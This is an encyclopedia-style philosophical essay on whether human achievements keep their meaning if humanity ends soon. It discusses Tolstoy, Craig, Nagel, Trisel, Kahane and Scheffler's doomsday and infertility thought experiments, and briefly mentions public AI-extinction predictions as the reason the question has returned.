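# Do human achievements need humanity to last in order to have meaning?

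## Meaning, achievement and the end of humanity

Whether human achievements need humanity to last in order to have meaning is a question in the philosophy of life's meaning, the part of value theory that deals with what makes a life or an activity significant. The worry behind it already appears in the Biblical book Ecclesiastes, whose presumed author, Koheleth, described life as futile, a pursuit of wind. Analytic philosophers, who belong to the main tradition in English-speaking universities, have treated life's meaning as a distinct field only since the 1980s or so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007). Their debate about how far meaning depends on future generations is more recent.

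Suppose a mathematician finishes a proof after twelve years of work, and her colleagues check it and find no mistake. A week later she learns that no human being will be alive a hundred years from now. The theorem is still true, the proof is valid, and she did what she set out to do. But she has lost the students who would have learned the proof in later centuries, the further theorems that people would have built on it, and any fame that might have outlived her grandchildren. She may also have lost her pleasure in the work. Philosophers disagree about whether the work has lost its meaning too.

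Whether achievements need humanity to last in order to have meaning is a narrower question than whether the end of humanity would be bad. Humanity's end could be a catastrophe because of the people who would die, or because of the future lives it would prevent, without changing the worth of a finished proof.

### Meaning in life

Meaning in life is what makes a person's life or activity significant or worthwhile, as opposed to merely pleasant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that meaning is good for its own sake and that it comes in degrees, so one life, or one stretch of a life, can have more of it than another. The usual examples fall under the traditional headings of the good (love and moral action), the true (enquiry and discovery) and the beautiful (creative work). A mathematician's proof is a standard example of the true.

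Philosophers agree less about what these examples have in common. Some treat meaning as a cluster of ideas, including deserving admiration, having a noteworthy impact and living out a compelling life story. If the mathematician's work has meaning because it deserves admiration, it is hard to see why it should deserve less after the news, but if it has meaning because of its impact, it can have much less impact in a hundred years.

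Meaning is different from happiness. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give anyone who plugged into it whatever pleasant experiences they liked. A life in the machine could be happy, but very few people think it would likely be meaningful. A person may also gain meaning at the expense of their own welfare, by giving up comfort and health to help others. The reception of Vincent van Gogh's paintings after his death seems to have added meaning to his life, though it could not have made him any better off. If so, some of the meaning of a person's work depends on later events, and the work might have less meaning if those events never happen.

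Moral worth is also different from meaning. Someone can make her life more meaningful by making a scientific discovery or becoming an excellent dancer, but neither makes her a better person. The mathematician may have been vain and neglected her friends for all twelve years. That would be a fair criticism of her, and perhaps of her life as a whole, but it would not show that the proof was pointless.

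Finally, meaning in life is a property of persons and what they do, while "the meaning of life", in its strict sense, is the point or purpose of the human species. Many people assume that only a God who made humanity for a purpose could give the species a point, though some philosophers have offered accounts without one. On the most influential religious view, God's purpose determines both kinds of meaning, because a person's life has meaning exactly to the degree that she carries out the purpose God has assigned her. Without some such link, humanity might have no purpose and still contain many meaningful lives. Even if humanity did have a purpose, we would need a further argument to show that the mathematician's proof owed its meaning to that purpose.

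### Final value, instrumental value and achievement

Something has instrumental value because of what it brings about, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the distinction by asking why it is good to help people in need. It is good because their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If one goes on to ask what is good about pleasure, and so on, eventually the only answer left is that something just is good. That thing has final value, and the earlier things in the chain get their value from it.

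The proof probably has both kinds. It has instrumental value so far as it helps people prove other theorems or build useful things. It may also have final value as a piece of knowledge. The philosopher William Frankena included truth, knowledge and understanding in one of the most comprehensive lists of things good in themselves. Nobody disputes that an early end to humanity would destroy a good deal of instrumental value, since a bridge is not much use if no one will cross it, so the hard cases concern final value.

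Even if the proof is valuable for its own sake, its value may still depend on things outside it, including what happens in a hundred years. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated the two relevant distinctions in 1983. Final value, which a thing has for its own sake, contrasts with instrumental value. Intrinsic value, in her strict sense, is the value a thing has because of its internal properties, and it contrasts with extrinsic value, which depends on the thing's relations to other things. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, note that from a traditional point of view there seems to be no difference between final and intrinsic value. Examples suggest that there is. The pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable for its own sake, but only because of what Lincoln did with it; a physically identical pen would not have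 that value. Korsgaard also mentions luxurious instruments, which people value for their own sakes on condition that they are useful.

So the proof could have final value that depends on its relation to something else, such as the continued practice of mathematics, though whether it does is open to argument. G. E. Moore, a founder of analytic philosophy, proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. Someone who imagines the mathematician's twelve years and her proof with no later history, and still finds them good, has some reason to think that their value doesn't depend on the future. But that reason is only as strong as the assumption that final value depends on internal properties alone, and Lincoln's pen would fail the same test.

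A few philosophers deny that anything has intrinsic value. Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is extrinsic, meaning that whatever is good is good only for the sake of something else. On that view, an early end to humanity looks more threatening, because it would cut off the further goods that give the proof its value. Beardsley's main argument was that no one could know that a thing had intrinsic value. This is a weak reason to deny that anything does, since there may be facts about value that people cannot know.

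An achievement is, roughly, a result that a person or group brings about through effort and skill, where luck does not explain the success. The word covers both the twelve years of work and the resulting proof, which may be valuable in different ways. Philosophers have more exact theories, but this definition is enough to state the disagreement.

### Three claims about lasting

The permanence claim is that an achievement has meaning only if it or its effects last forever. Leo Tolstoy made the best-known argument of this type. The survival claim is that much of what we do has meaning only if humanity continues for a good while after us. The independence claim is that an achievement can have full meaning whatever happens afterwards.

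The three claims differ in how long humanity must last after someone finishes a piece of work for that work to have meaning. If the work's effects last no longer than people do, the permanence claim requires humanity to last forever. The survival claim requires it to last longer than some finite span, which may differ from one activity to another. The independence claim sets no minimum.

Someone who accepts the permanence claim must say, oddly, that the news takes no meaning from the mathematician's proof, because the proof never had any. Humanity was always going to die out eventually, so her work was never going to last unless a God or an immortal soul preserved it, and she has lost only an illusion. A defender of the survival claim can say that the news may take meaning away. If proving theorems is one of the activities that need a future, and a century is too short, then her work has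 less meaning than it would have had if people had gone on doing mathematics for another few thousand years. A defender of the independence claim will say that she has lost readers and applications, and perhaps the motivation to continue, but that the proof means as much as it would have if humanity had lasted.

The survival claim can be true while the permanence claim is false. People who plant an oak wood for their great-grandchildren need there to be great-grandchildren, or at least somebody, to walk in it, but they do not need it to be standing in a trillion years. The distinction is easy to miss because people usually reply to Tolstoy by pointing to something plainly worth doing that will not last, such as relieving a person's pain. If the reply works, it shows that nothing has to last forever to matter, but it leaves open whether some things have to last for a few generations.

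The permanence claim also does not strictly require humanity to survive. Some religious philosophers hold that God would remember a good life forever. If so, its effects would be permanent even after humanity died out.

The survival and independence claims can both be true, because neither covers every human activity. The oak wood may need a future while an evening of singing with friends needs none, and the dispute is then about which group the proof belongs to. Some positions fall between the two claims. Samuel Scheffler, whose thought experiments about a world that ends after us are central to the recent debate, holds that very little meaning would remain in our lives if humanity were about to go extinct. Some of his opponents reply that much would remain, though a longer future would offer more. Since meaning comes in degrees, they can coherently say that the proof has lost some of its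 meaning and kept most of it.

### An end that is near and an end that is remote

Humanity will end even if people avoid every disaster of their own making. According to the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, a comet or a nearby supernova could kill everyone, and if neither does, the sun's growing radiation will destroy plant life in millions or even a billion years and later evaporate the oceans. People who had moved to other planets by then would still face changes in the universe as a whole. The most likely is its "heat death", in which expansion cools it towards absolute zero, though theories about this are more speculative.

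The blog's author grants that such a remote end makes almost no difference to what anyone should do this year, but thinks it matters a great deal for how we understand the purpose of human life. This is because people so often picture that purpose as a perfect society that never ends or as immortal works of art, when one day no one will be left to read Shakespeare.

In the mathematician's case humanity's end is near, and comparing it with a distant end helps to tell the three claims apart. On the permanence claim, a billion years is no better than a hundred, since both fall infinitely short of forever. Yet most people who know that the sun will one day make the earth uninhabitable carry on with their work undisturbed, and many of them would be shaken by the mathematician's news. Anyone who reacts this way, and thinks the reaction makes sense, has a reason to look beyond the permanence claim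 for an explanation. The survival claim provides one, and another is that a near end would hurt people we know.

### What people would feel and what would be true

These reactions are limited evidence. If the mathematician hears the news and cannot bring herself to open her notebooks again, that is a fact about her psychology. It does not settle whether the work has really become less worth doing, because her despair could be mistaken. People who rarely worry about the death of the sun could also be mistaken, since it may still make what they do less worthwhile.

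How much feeling and value can differ depends on a wider dispute about meaning. Objectivists think some activities are worthwhile at least partly because of what they are, so a person can care about the wrong thing. Their stock examples are people who devote themselves to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on their heads or to spitting long distances. For an objectivist, the mathematician's loss of heart is at most evidence about the value of her proof. Subjectivists hold that meaning depends on a person's own attitudes, such as what she loves or which goals she ranks highly. If they are right, predicting what people would stop caring about comes much closer to predicting what would stop having meaning. On their view, a mathematician who kept caring about her proof to the end would also lose nothing.

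Susan Wolf's influential view combines the two. She writes that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness," so a project must be worth caring about and the person must care about it. On Wolf's account, the mathematician's work could lose its meaning but keep its worth if the news made her stop caring about it. That would be a real loss for her, but it would not support the idea that proofs need a future to be worth finding. Arguments like Scheffler's, which start from how people would react to the end of humanity, therefore need a further step to reach a conclusion about value.

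### Why the question has come up again

For most of history, predictions that humanity would soon end were mainly religious prophecies. Now people who build AI discuss the possibility in public, some as a danger and some as a hope. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, describes a flurry of predictions by industry insiders in September 2026 that AI could one day wipe out humanity. He traces the more hopeful version to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1987 that machines would surpass people and that people could be proud to have them as descendants.

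On 5 October 2026 the entrepreneur Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer, and Musk's "biological bootloader" is humanity. He had used the phrase before as a warning, and International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported the post as a recasting of that warning. Torres, a critic of such ideas, writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace human beings. The post leaves open what happens to humanity once superintelligence exists. Wright notes that Musk had endorsed a call for the leading AI companies to slow down only weeks earlier.

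## The claim that only what lasts forever can matter

The permanence claim requires more of the future than the other two claims about lasting. Leo Tolstoy came to it through a personal crisis, which he described in *A Confession* (1884). He was about fifty, healthy and famous, with a loving family and a growing estate. While planning for the estate, he would suddenly think that he would own some 16,000 acres and 300 horses, "and what then?" He asked the same about becoming more famous than Shakespeare or Molière, and found no answer. He and everyone he loved would fall sick and die, people would forget whatever he had done, and he could not see why anyone who knew this went on making an effort.

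Tolstoy compared himself to a traveller in an Eastern fable who escapes a wild beast by climbing into a dry well with a dragon at the bottom. The traveller clings to a twig while two mice gnaw through it, and he licks a few drops of honey from the leaves. For Tolstoy, the honey had been his family and his writing. They no longer gave him pleasure, because his family would die too, and his books would perish and be forgotten.

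For a time Tolstoy had believed that a person's life gets its point from the progress of humanity, but he gave that up. To know what he was for, he would first have to know what humanity as a whole was for, and he had seen only a tiny part of it. So a long human future would not have helped him. Religious faith did. He saw it sustaining the labouring people around him, and he wrote that it gives a finite life an infinite meaning. He never stopped demanding something that death could not destroy, but he came to believe that it exists.

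The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig makes the same demand more systematically. In *The Absurdity of Life Without God*, he describes humanity as "a doomed race in a dying universe" whose stars will all burn out. He grants that a person's life may have relative significance because it influenced other people or changed history. But if everything it influenced comes to nothing, he thinks that influence has no ultimate significance. He applies this to scientists who add to human knowledge, doctors who study how to relieve pain and diplomats who work for peace. Without God, he thinks, even our friendships are in the end "utterly meaningless".

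Craig thinks that ultimate meaning requires both immortality and God. To show that immortality alone isn't enough, he retells a science-fiction story in which an astronaut stranded on a barren rock tries to poison himself, but drinks from the wrong vial and becomes immortal. The astronaut's life will now go on forever, but it is as pointless as it was before.

### The shared argument

Tolstoy's and Craig's reasoning has a common core:

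1. One day humanity, everything it has made and every effect of what it did will be gone.
2. If so, nothing that anyone does makes a difference in the end.
3. Whatever makes no difference in the end has no meaning.
4. Therefore nothing that anyone does has meaning.

Tolstoy and Craig both avoid the conclusion that nothing matters by denying that everything ends. In their view, an immortal soul in the presence of God is a permanent result of how a person lived, so human lives do make a difference in the end.

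In *A Free Man's Worship* (1903), Bertrand Russell treated it as nearly certain that all human achievement will one day lie under "the debris of a universe in ruins", and said that we must build our lives on "unyielding despair". He still thought a great deal was worth doing. People can know, criticise and create, and they can go on respecting truth and beauty although the universe is indifferent to both. They can also comfort one another, which Russell thought more urgent because life is short.

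Russell still had some wish for permanence. He urged his readers to "burn with passion for eternal things", and took comfort that the past cannot change, so the good in people's lives becomes eternal once it has happened. In 1929 he wrote that the essay depended on a more Platonic metaphysics than he held by then. His advice to help one's fellow sufferers does not seem to need such a metaphysics.

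Opponents of the argument usually grant that everything ends. It is less clear that nothing makes a difference "in the end", because the phrase can mean "at the last moment" or "when everything has been counted". A doctor who cures a child makes no difference to the final state of the universe, but she does change its history, which now includes the child's recovery. Craig means the last moment. In *Is Life Absurd without God?* (2010), he grants that it will always be true that the Third Reich lost the Second World War, but replies "but so what?", since the universe will end up cold and lifeless regardless of who won.

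On that reading the second premise is plausible, but the third becomes very hard to believe. It implies that two histories that end the same way are equally meaningless, even if only one contains a genocide. Craig anticipates the reply that the outcome of the war mattered because good triumphed over evil, and rejects it because he thinks there are no objective moral values without God. But that is a separate argument about where value comes from. If it worked, it would apply equally to a godless universe that lasted forever, so it doesn't support the claim that things must last to matter.

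### Mattering in a million years

People often express the third premise by saying that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Thomas Nagel begins *The Absurd* (1971) with this remark. He replies that if it is true, then by the same reasoning, facts about that distant time do not matter today. One of those facts is that our present actions will have stopped mattering, so we need not be troubled by that either.

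Nagel's reply is that people who despair because nothing they do now will matter in a million years are being inconsistent. If a gap that long stops their work from mattering then, it also stops anything that is true then from mattering now, so they have to give up either the belief or the despair. The reply does not prove that anything matters now or that the distant future is unimportant. An engineer who buries nuclear waste has good reason to care whether it leaks in a hundred thousand years. She would reject the belief from the start, because her work may matter a great deal to whoever is alive then.

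Craig objects that Nagel confuses two senses of "does not matter": "makes no difference" and "is ultimately insignificant". Causes run from past to future, so nothing that happens in a million years makes a difference to us now, but we can't infer from this whether it is important. Craig is right about causation, but the distinction also weakens his own side's argument. If "matter" just means "have effects", then the remark that nothing we do now will matter in a million years means only that our actions will have no effects then. Someone still has to show that such actions are unimportant today.

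Nagel goes on to make much the same point. He argues that whether something will matter in a million years could be crucial only if that depended on whether it matters, period. Suppose that someone is happy today. If "matter" means "have importance", we cannot know that her happiness will not matter in a million years unless we already know that it doesn't matter at all, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. If "matter" means "have effects", the remark doesn't prove that her happiness is unimportant. Someone can still hold that importance consists in having everlasting effects, but they need some other reason for it.

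Nagel's other well-known reply is to ask whether a life that is absurd when it lasts seventy years wouldn't be infinitely absurd if it lasted through eternity. This shows that extra time alone can't rescue a life that is pointless for some other reason. Craig agrees, as the story of the astronaut makes clear, but says that Nagel has confused necessary conditions with sufficient ones. Craig is right that endless time could be necessary for meaning without being sufficient, just as a plant needs water but won't grow with water alone. Still, he needs to explain why an activity that seems worthwhile in itself should lose all its meaning without endless time, when endless time adds no meaning to an activity that has none.

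### Whether reasons have to go on forever

Tolstoy's "what then?" suggests one explanation. Perhaps the point of each thing we do lies in something later. We study to earn money, and earn money to pay for food and housing, which keep us alive so that we can go on working. If the series stops at death, all of it seems to have been for nothing. Helping other people only postpones the problem, because they will die too.

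Nagel answers that chains of reasons often end within life. It is reasonable to take aspirin for a headache, to visit an exhibition by a painter one admires or to keep a child's hand off a hot stove, and none of these needs a further purpose. If every reason needed another reason outside it, even an infinite chain would never be complete, so nothing could count as a reason.

Craig replies that he never asked for an infinite series, since his own ends in God, the highest good. He asks whether an atheist has any adequate place to stop. Nagel had already doubted that a larger purpose would help. If we learned that other creatures were raising us for food, he argued, we would have a role in a larger enterprise, but that role would not make our lives meaningful to us. Nagel admits that serving God is different, because believers hope to share in God's glory, but he thinks we can step back from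 that purpose too and ask what its point is. Craig thinks the food example supports his own view, because it shows that the final purpose must be a worthy one.

By this stage both philosophers accept that some things are worth having without any further purpose. They still disagree seriously about which things these are, but the disagreement is no longer about time. If God is a fitting end to the series because God is supremely good, Craig needs a reason why relieving a child's pain isn't also good enough to end it. It isn't obvious that the child's being dead in a century is such a reason.

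Other critics have attacked the idea of ultimate purpose itself. *On God and Our Ultimate Purpose* develops Nagel's point into the claim that the concept is incoherent, so a life could not have ultimate significance even if God existed. *Fairness and Futility* applies Craig's own standard to his view that God guarantees justice in the end. If God does guarantee it, the paper argues, our actions play no causal part in bringing the good about, and under a slightly amended version of Craig's definition of futility, they are futile because God exists.

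Nagel thought that the bad arguments were clumsy attempts to express something true. We cannot help taking our lives seriously, yet we can always step back and see that everything we are serious about is open to doubt, and we carry on regardless. In his view this is what makes life absurd, and talk of a million years is a metaphor for stepping back. A mouse avoids absurdity only because it can't see that it is a mouse. People could still step back if humanity lasted forever, so permanence would not remove the absurdity Nagel describes. He did not think it needed removing, and recommended irony rather than despair.

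### The wish to leave a trace

The demand for permanence may come more from an ordinary wish to leave something behind than from arguments about the universe. In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (2004), Brooke Alan Trisel attributes it to this wish and cites the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who observed in 1906 that everyone leaves traces, such as a house, a fortune, a book or children. Ostwald added that physical remains like the pyramids don't fully satisfy us, because we want other people to see and understand them. The philosopher Ernest Partridge went further, arguing that people have a basic need to care about things that will outlast them. He cited wills, posthumous books and the fund behind the Nobel Prizes as evidence, and thought our lives would be empty and pointless without the idea of posterity.

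Trisel finds one main argument in writers of this kind, which is that people want to leave an enduring trace that others will appreciate. This requires future generations, so it matters how long humanity lasts. The conclusion is weaker than the permanence claim, since a trace could endure for a thousand years and then vanish. But the wish has no natural limit, and Tolstoy's seems to have grown into a wish for people to remember his works forever.

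Trisel accepts that some goals depend on posterity. William Faulkner said that a writer wants to leave "a scratch on that wall" of oblivion for somebody to see in a thousand years. A novelist with only that aim would have no reason to continue if humanity were going to die out in six months. But Trisel replies that few of our goals are like this. People graduate, marry, travel and finish books within their own lifetimes. Conservationists may work for the survival of other species, which human extinction might even help. Besides, much of what makes life worth living, such as enjoying beautiful things or being with friends, has little to do with achieving goals.

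Trisel also doubts that the wish for humanity to last is as generous as it looks. People in the future might despise our art and philosophy, destroy all of it and remove every sign that we existed, while living long and healthy lives thanks to medicines that we discovered and they claim as their own. Trisel suspects that we would then no longer care how long these people lasted. If so, those who long for posterity mostly want other people to think them important, and care less about helping future generations. The case is less decisive than he suggests, because someone who had spent her life on one of the medicines might be sorry to lose the credit and still be very glad that it worked.

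A work's importance may also be the cause of its lasting rather than the result. According to Trisel, a book usually lasts because people found it important enough to preserve. They could tell it was good without waiting to see how long it would last.

### Reasonable and unreasonable standards

Trisel mainly objects that people turn this wish into a standard and then judge everything by it. As a young man, Tolstoy judged his efforts by whether he was improving and making progress, and his career was a great success by that standard. Later, apparently without noticing, he added the condition that nobody should ever forget his works, which meant he had failed. Trisel thinks Tolstoy had only changed his standard but believed he had discovered something about human life.

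The added condition that works must last forever can be easy to miss in a sensible-sounding claim such as "If my works will be destroyed, then my efforts will have been futile." Everything perishes eventually, so "will be destroyed" means "will not last forever", and the claim is much less persuasive when worded that way.

Trisel's main example is a girl who has fallen down a well and is in terrible pain. Her father learns that the human race will perish in two weeks, and tells the people around him that there is no point in helping her. They look at him with disgust and pull her out. The father's standard is that helping his daughter is worthwhile only if humanity lasts more than two weeks. The others use a better standard, that helping her is worthwhile if it will relieve her pain.

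For Trisel, a reasonable standard measures an effort by what the person set out to do, is achievable by a human being, and does not depend on how long the result will last. A writer might aim to produce an excellent book, regardless of how long people go on reading it. An unreasonable standard guarantees failure. Nobody is distressed that they cannot jump to the moon, and Trisel recommends the same attitude towards being unable to leave an everlasting trace. Trisel believes that if a god announced that only everlasting works were significant, we would reject this standard as unreasonable, so it is odd that some people impose it on themselves.

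A defender of permanence can answer parts of this by pointing out that people sometimes learn by raising a standard. Tolstoy reports that his belief in progress had already failed him when his brother died young, slowly and in pain, without understanding why he had lived. He could say that his old standard had always been too low, and that success had kept him from seeing it.

The defender can also say that an impossible standard may still be the right one. A person whose spinal injury will never heal is not unreasonable to count her paralysis as a loss. She may be wise not to dwell on it, but the loss is real. Likewise, if everlasting works would have a kind of meaning that ours lack, ours still lack it even though we can't make everlasting ones. Trisel can reply that we are free to choose our standards, because he does not believe in objective ones. Anyone who does believe in them will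 reject this reply, so the two sides disagree about whether meaning depends on our attitudes.

The girl in the well is harder to answer, because objectivists and subjectivists alike can see that the father is wrong. Craig can agree that the neighbours should pull her out, since he allows that we have "subsidiary purposes and conditional values" without God and denies only that anything ultimately matters. This protects his position from the example, but if rescuing a child can be entirely worth doing without ultimate meaning, an atheist may wonder why she should miss ultimate meaning. Craig therefore needs the stronger claim that ordinary activities become meaningless because life as a whole lacks ultimate meaning. Nagel denies this when he says that we have sufficient reason to take aspirin for a headache or to keep a child's hand off a hot stove, whether or not life as a whole has any justification.

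Perhaps the best remaining defence appeals to stories. Seachris (2010), in *Death, futility, and the proleptic power of narrative ending*, argues that the way a story ends has a special influence on how we judge the whole. If the human story ends in death and dissolution, that may affect how we judge everything that came before. This could explain why the thought of a dead universe depresses people even after they have read Nagel, but it is less clear that it justifies their reaction. A bad final chapter spoils a novel partly because the earlier chapters were leading up to it, and relieving the girl's pain wasn't leading up to the heat death of the universe.

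### Too small to matter

People who worry that everything will end often worry about size as well. Russell wrote of "the petty planet on which our bodies impotently crawl", and Craig calls us insignificant specks. These worries are separate, because humanity could last forever and still be tiny in an infinite universe, or could end soon in a universe so small that humans were large by comparison. Nagel responds to the worry about size by asking how an absurd life could become less absurd if we grew to fill the universe.

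Guy Kahane takes the worry more seriously in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013). He separates a thing's value from its significance, by which he means how much attention and concern it deserves given everything else of value in view. Pain is equally bad in a small universe and a large one, but significance changes with the context. A stain on your suit may deserve some attention on an ordinary day and none if you have just witnessed a terrible tragedy. An event that fills pages of a local newspaper may get a footnote in a history of the county and no mention in a history of the country. It is natural to conclude that humanity would not appear at all in a history of the whole universe.

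Kahane thinks the series breaks down at the last step. Going from the county to the country adds many other people whose lives matter, but going from the earth to the universe adds a huge amount of space and, for all we know, nothing of value. He argues that human beings and other sentient creatures have value, and that if there is no life elsewhere, nothing else does, which would make our cosmic significance immense. If there are many other civilisations, we are much less significant, but because of those other minds and not because of the empty space. We don't yet know which is true.

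For the same reason, Kahane believes that a perfect God would make us less significant, because our value would be negligible beside God's. Craig holds the opposite view, but the two are partly addressing different questions. Kahane compares our value with everything else's, whereas Craig is thinking of a lasting relationship with the highest good, which a believer can have without rivaling God in value.

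None of this makes any one person important on the cosmic scale. There are billions of other people, so a mathematician who proves a theorem is insignificant by Kahane's measure even if humanity is alone. But her proof can be just as valuable as it seemed, and only someone who expected to be cosmically important has reason to be disappointed. The philosopher Joshua Glasgow, a guest on Hotel Bar Sessions' *What if our cosmic unimportance is itself not all that important?*, thinks that pursuing cosmic importance harms people and that accepting their smallness would make them freer.

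Kahane's distinction also bears on the idea that we need to leave a lasting mark. A supernova has enormous effects, but it has no significance if it makes no difference to anything of value. So effects matter only when they change something that is already valuable, and some things must have value that doesn't come from their effects. This counts against the premise that whatever makes no difference in the end has no meaning.

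Kahane holds that human extinction, whenever it comes, cannot reduce the intrinsic value that people have already brought about, though a longer future would add more. This answers the claim that only what lasts forever can matter well when an achievement's value depends only on its own features. But Kahane also argues that rarity makes things more valuable, and that life on earth would be more special if it existed only briefly between billions of lifeless years. If so, what comes before and after us can add to the value of what we do. It is hard to see why it could never reduce that value too, so his argument leaves room for Scheffler's weaker claim that much of what we value depends on other people living after us.

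## Scheffler's thought experiments about a world that ends after us

Much of the recent debate about the survival claim goes back to two thought experiments. Scheffler (2012) described them in *The Afterlife*, lectures at Berkeley that became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He takes it for granted that other people will go on living after he dies. He calls this the collective afterlife, to distinguish it from the personal afterlife of religion, which he does not believe in. He does not think that humanity has to last forever for our lives to matter, but he asks what would happen to our values if we knew there would be no collective afterlife.

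In these thought experiments, Scheffler predicts how "we" would react. By "we" he means himself and people who share his attitudes, chiefly those who expect no personal afterlife. He does not claim that everyone would react the same way.

### Doomsday and infertility

In the doomsday scenario, you know that you will live a normal lifespan, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death.

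Scheffler doesn't specify how you found out or whether anyone else knows. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, fills in some of the details. If almost everyone heard the news and stopped going to work, the economy would collapse and people might have to fight for basic necessities. That would be bad for you, but for reasons that have little to do with future generations. So Timmerman supposes that people go on meeting their obligations and looking after their own interests.

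The infertility scenario comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which human beings have become infertile and there has been no recorded birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still live out a normal lifespan, but humanity will end when they die.

Scheffler needs the infertility scenario because the asteroid kills people you love. Those still alive thirty days after your death will die suddenly, and most will die too early. That would horrify you even if the rest of humanity survived, so your horror is poor evidence that you care about humanity as such. In the infertility scenario nobody has to die early, so if it still horrifies you, the reason can't be the premature deaths of your friends and family. Scheffler adds, in a passage of his book included in Oxford University Press' *Woody Allen, P.D. James, and Bernard Williams walk into a philosophy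 book…*, that the horror can't be about any identifiable people, except those now alive who might suffer from having no successors. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who edited Scheffler's book, finds it hard not to be unsettled by both scenarios and asks why, since you don't die early in either, according to a summary in the John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox*.

The infertility scenario leaves some other explanations open. Scheffler admits that nations, languages and religious communities would die out sooner, and that people who love them would grieve for them in particular. Timmerman points out that people who wanted children would miss out on having them. The youngest people would also grow old with nobody to feed or nurse them, so everyone might fear the scenario for selfish reasons. To deal with this last worry, Scheffler imagines that robots will keep the last people comfortable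 until they die. He finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths.

### What the dismay is supposed to reveal

Scheffler thinks few people would shrug at the doomsday asteroid and say it can't matter to them because they will be dead. He concludes that people care about things other than their own experiences. Someone might object that only the unpleasant experience of thinking about the asteroid bothers us. Scheffler answers that the thought wouldn't distress us if the destruction didn't already matter to us.

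Timmerman thinks Scheffler draws his conclusion too quickly. A person who believes that only experiences are good could still be dismayed, because the world will contain fewer good experiences than she had expected. This is a fair objection to any general claim that things other than experiences have value. It doesn't undermine the more modest claim that people care about more than their own experiences, since the lost experiences she regrets are not her own.

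Scheffler also thinks that few people would add up the good and bad consequences before deciding how to feel, even though the end of the earth would stop torture and oppression as well as love and joy. He takes this as a sign that we want more than the best overall outcome. This evidence is weaker because, as Timmerman says, people may assume that the good in human life outweighs the bad.

Scheffler expects profound dismay. Part of it is grief for particular people, and he explains much of the rest by our wish to preserve what we value, which he calls the conservative side of valuing. On his account, valuing something involves believing that it is valuable, being open to certain emotions about it, regarding those emotions as deserved, and treating facts about it as reasons to act. Someone can believe that choral singing is valuable and not care much when the local choir folds, whereas someone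 who values the choir worries when the tenors leave and sees a reason to find new ones. Scheffler therefore thinks that there is something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to be sustained.

Death already frustrates this wish, because the dead can't look after anything. People respond by writing wills and by joining traditions, which Scheffler describes as practices for preserving what people value beyond a single lifetime. A member of a tradition can see herself as a custodian of values that others will inherit. Friends, families and communities also give us what he calls a personalised relation to the future. If people who know us or belong to the same group will still be around, we can imagine the world after our death as a place where we would have been at home, "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. The asteroid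 would leave no one to carry out wills, inherit traditions or continue our communities.

This explains well why we would be sad, but it does not yet show that anything we do before the end would lose its point. A singer might be heartbroken that choirs will soon be gone and sing with more devotion because of it. Scheffler also needs a prediction about what people would stop wanting to do.

### The predicted loss of conviction

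Scheffler predicts that many activities would become less important to us, meaning that we would see weaker reasons to engage in them, be less emotionally invested in them and be less convinced that they were worthwhile. His first example is the search for a cure for cancer. Success may be a long way off, so an early end to humanity makes it less likely that anyone will ever find a cure. And most of a cure's value comes from the suffering it would prevent over many years, so even one found tomorrow would do much less good. Much other scientific and medical research is vulnerable for at least one of these reasons, as are many efforts to reform institutions, put up buildings or protect the environment.

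Scheffler also doubts that people would be as keen to have children who would die no later than thirty days after them. If they had none, they would also give up everything that goes with raising a family. People who work to preserve a tradition or help a nation flourish would know that they were going to fail.

Scheffler is less sure about art and scholarship. A novelist or a historian usually has readers in mind, and in the doomsday scenario they would still have some, though not for long. Historians, anthropologists and theoretical physicists might carry on as before, but he thinks this is not obvious.

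James's novel goes much further. Her characters lose interest in nearly everything, including sex, and the British government, which hopes the infertility is temporary, opens pornography shops to revive desire. The main character, an Oxford don called Theo Faron, still tries to enjoy books, music, food, wine and nature, but pleasure now comes rarely and he can hardly tell it from pain. Scheffler does not treat the novel as evidence, and he expects that real people would differ more over such pleasures than over cancer research. But he thinks James's picture may contain some truth. We usually think of reading, understanding the world and eating well as parts of a good human life, and our idea of a human life may tacitly include a place in a chain of generations. If that chain were about to end, a novel or an excellent meal might not offer the same rewards.

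Scheffler's argument depends only on the afterlife conjecture, not on this speculation. The conjecture is that people in an infertile world would stop believing in the value of many kinds of activity, see no reason to continue many of their usual pursuits and no longer care about them as they once had. The word "many" leaves room for exceptions, and he expects that friendship and relief from severe pain would still matter to people.

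One simple explanation for the conjecture is that people sensibly give up on goals they know they can't reach, as a cancer researcher might when she hears about the asteroid. Scheffler accepts this, but he thinks it leaves out something surprising about her attitude before the news. She was working cheerfully towards a cure that she did not expect to live to see. The prospect of everyone else's death discourages her, although the prospect of her own did not. He concludes that her work matters to her partly because she is confident that other people will be alive after her.

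Nothing would matter to us without oxygen, and the lack of some mineral in our diet might make us lose heart, but no one would say that the mineral matters more to us than our own future. Scheffler gives two reasons why the collective afterlife is different. We care about it in its own right, and we would see its disappearance as a reason why other things mattered less. Someone who finds that a missing mineral caused her gloom will probably conclude that her work was worthwhile all along, but the cancer researcher who hears about the asteroid will think that she has learned something about her work. The conjecture does not settle whether researchers, artists and everyone else would be right to lose conviction.

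### Morgenthau and Beauvoir

The idea that our activities depend on people who come after us predates Scheffler's lectures. In *The Significance of Future Generations*, Altshuler (2020) finds it in two earlier writers, who explain it differently.

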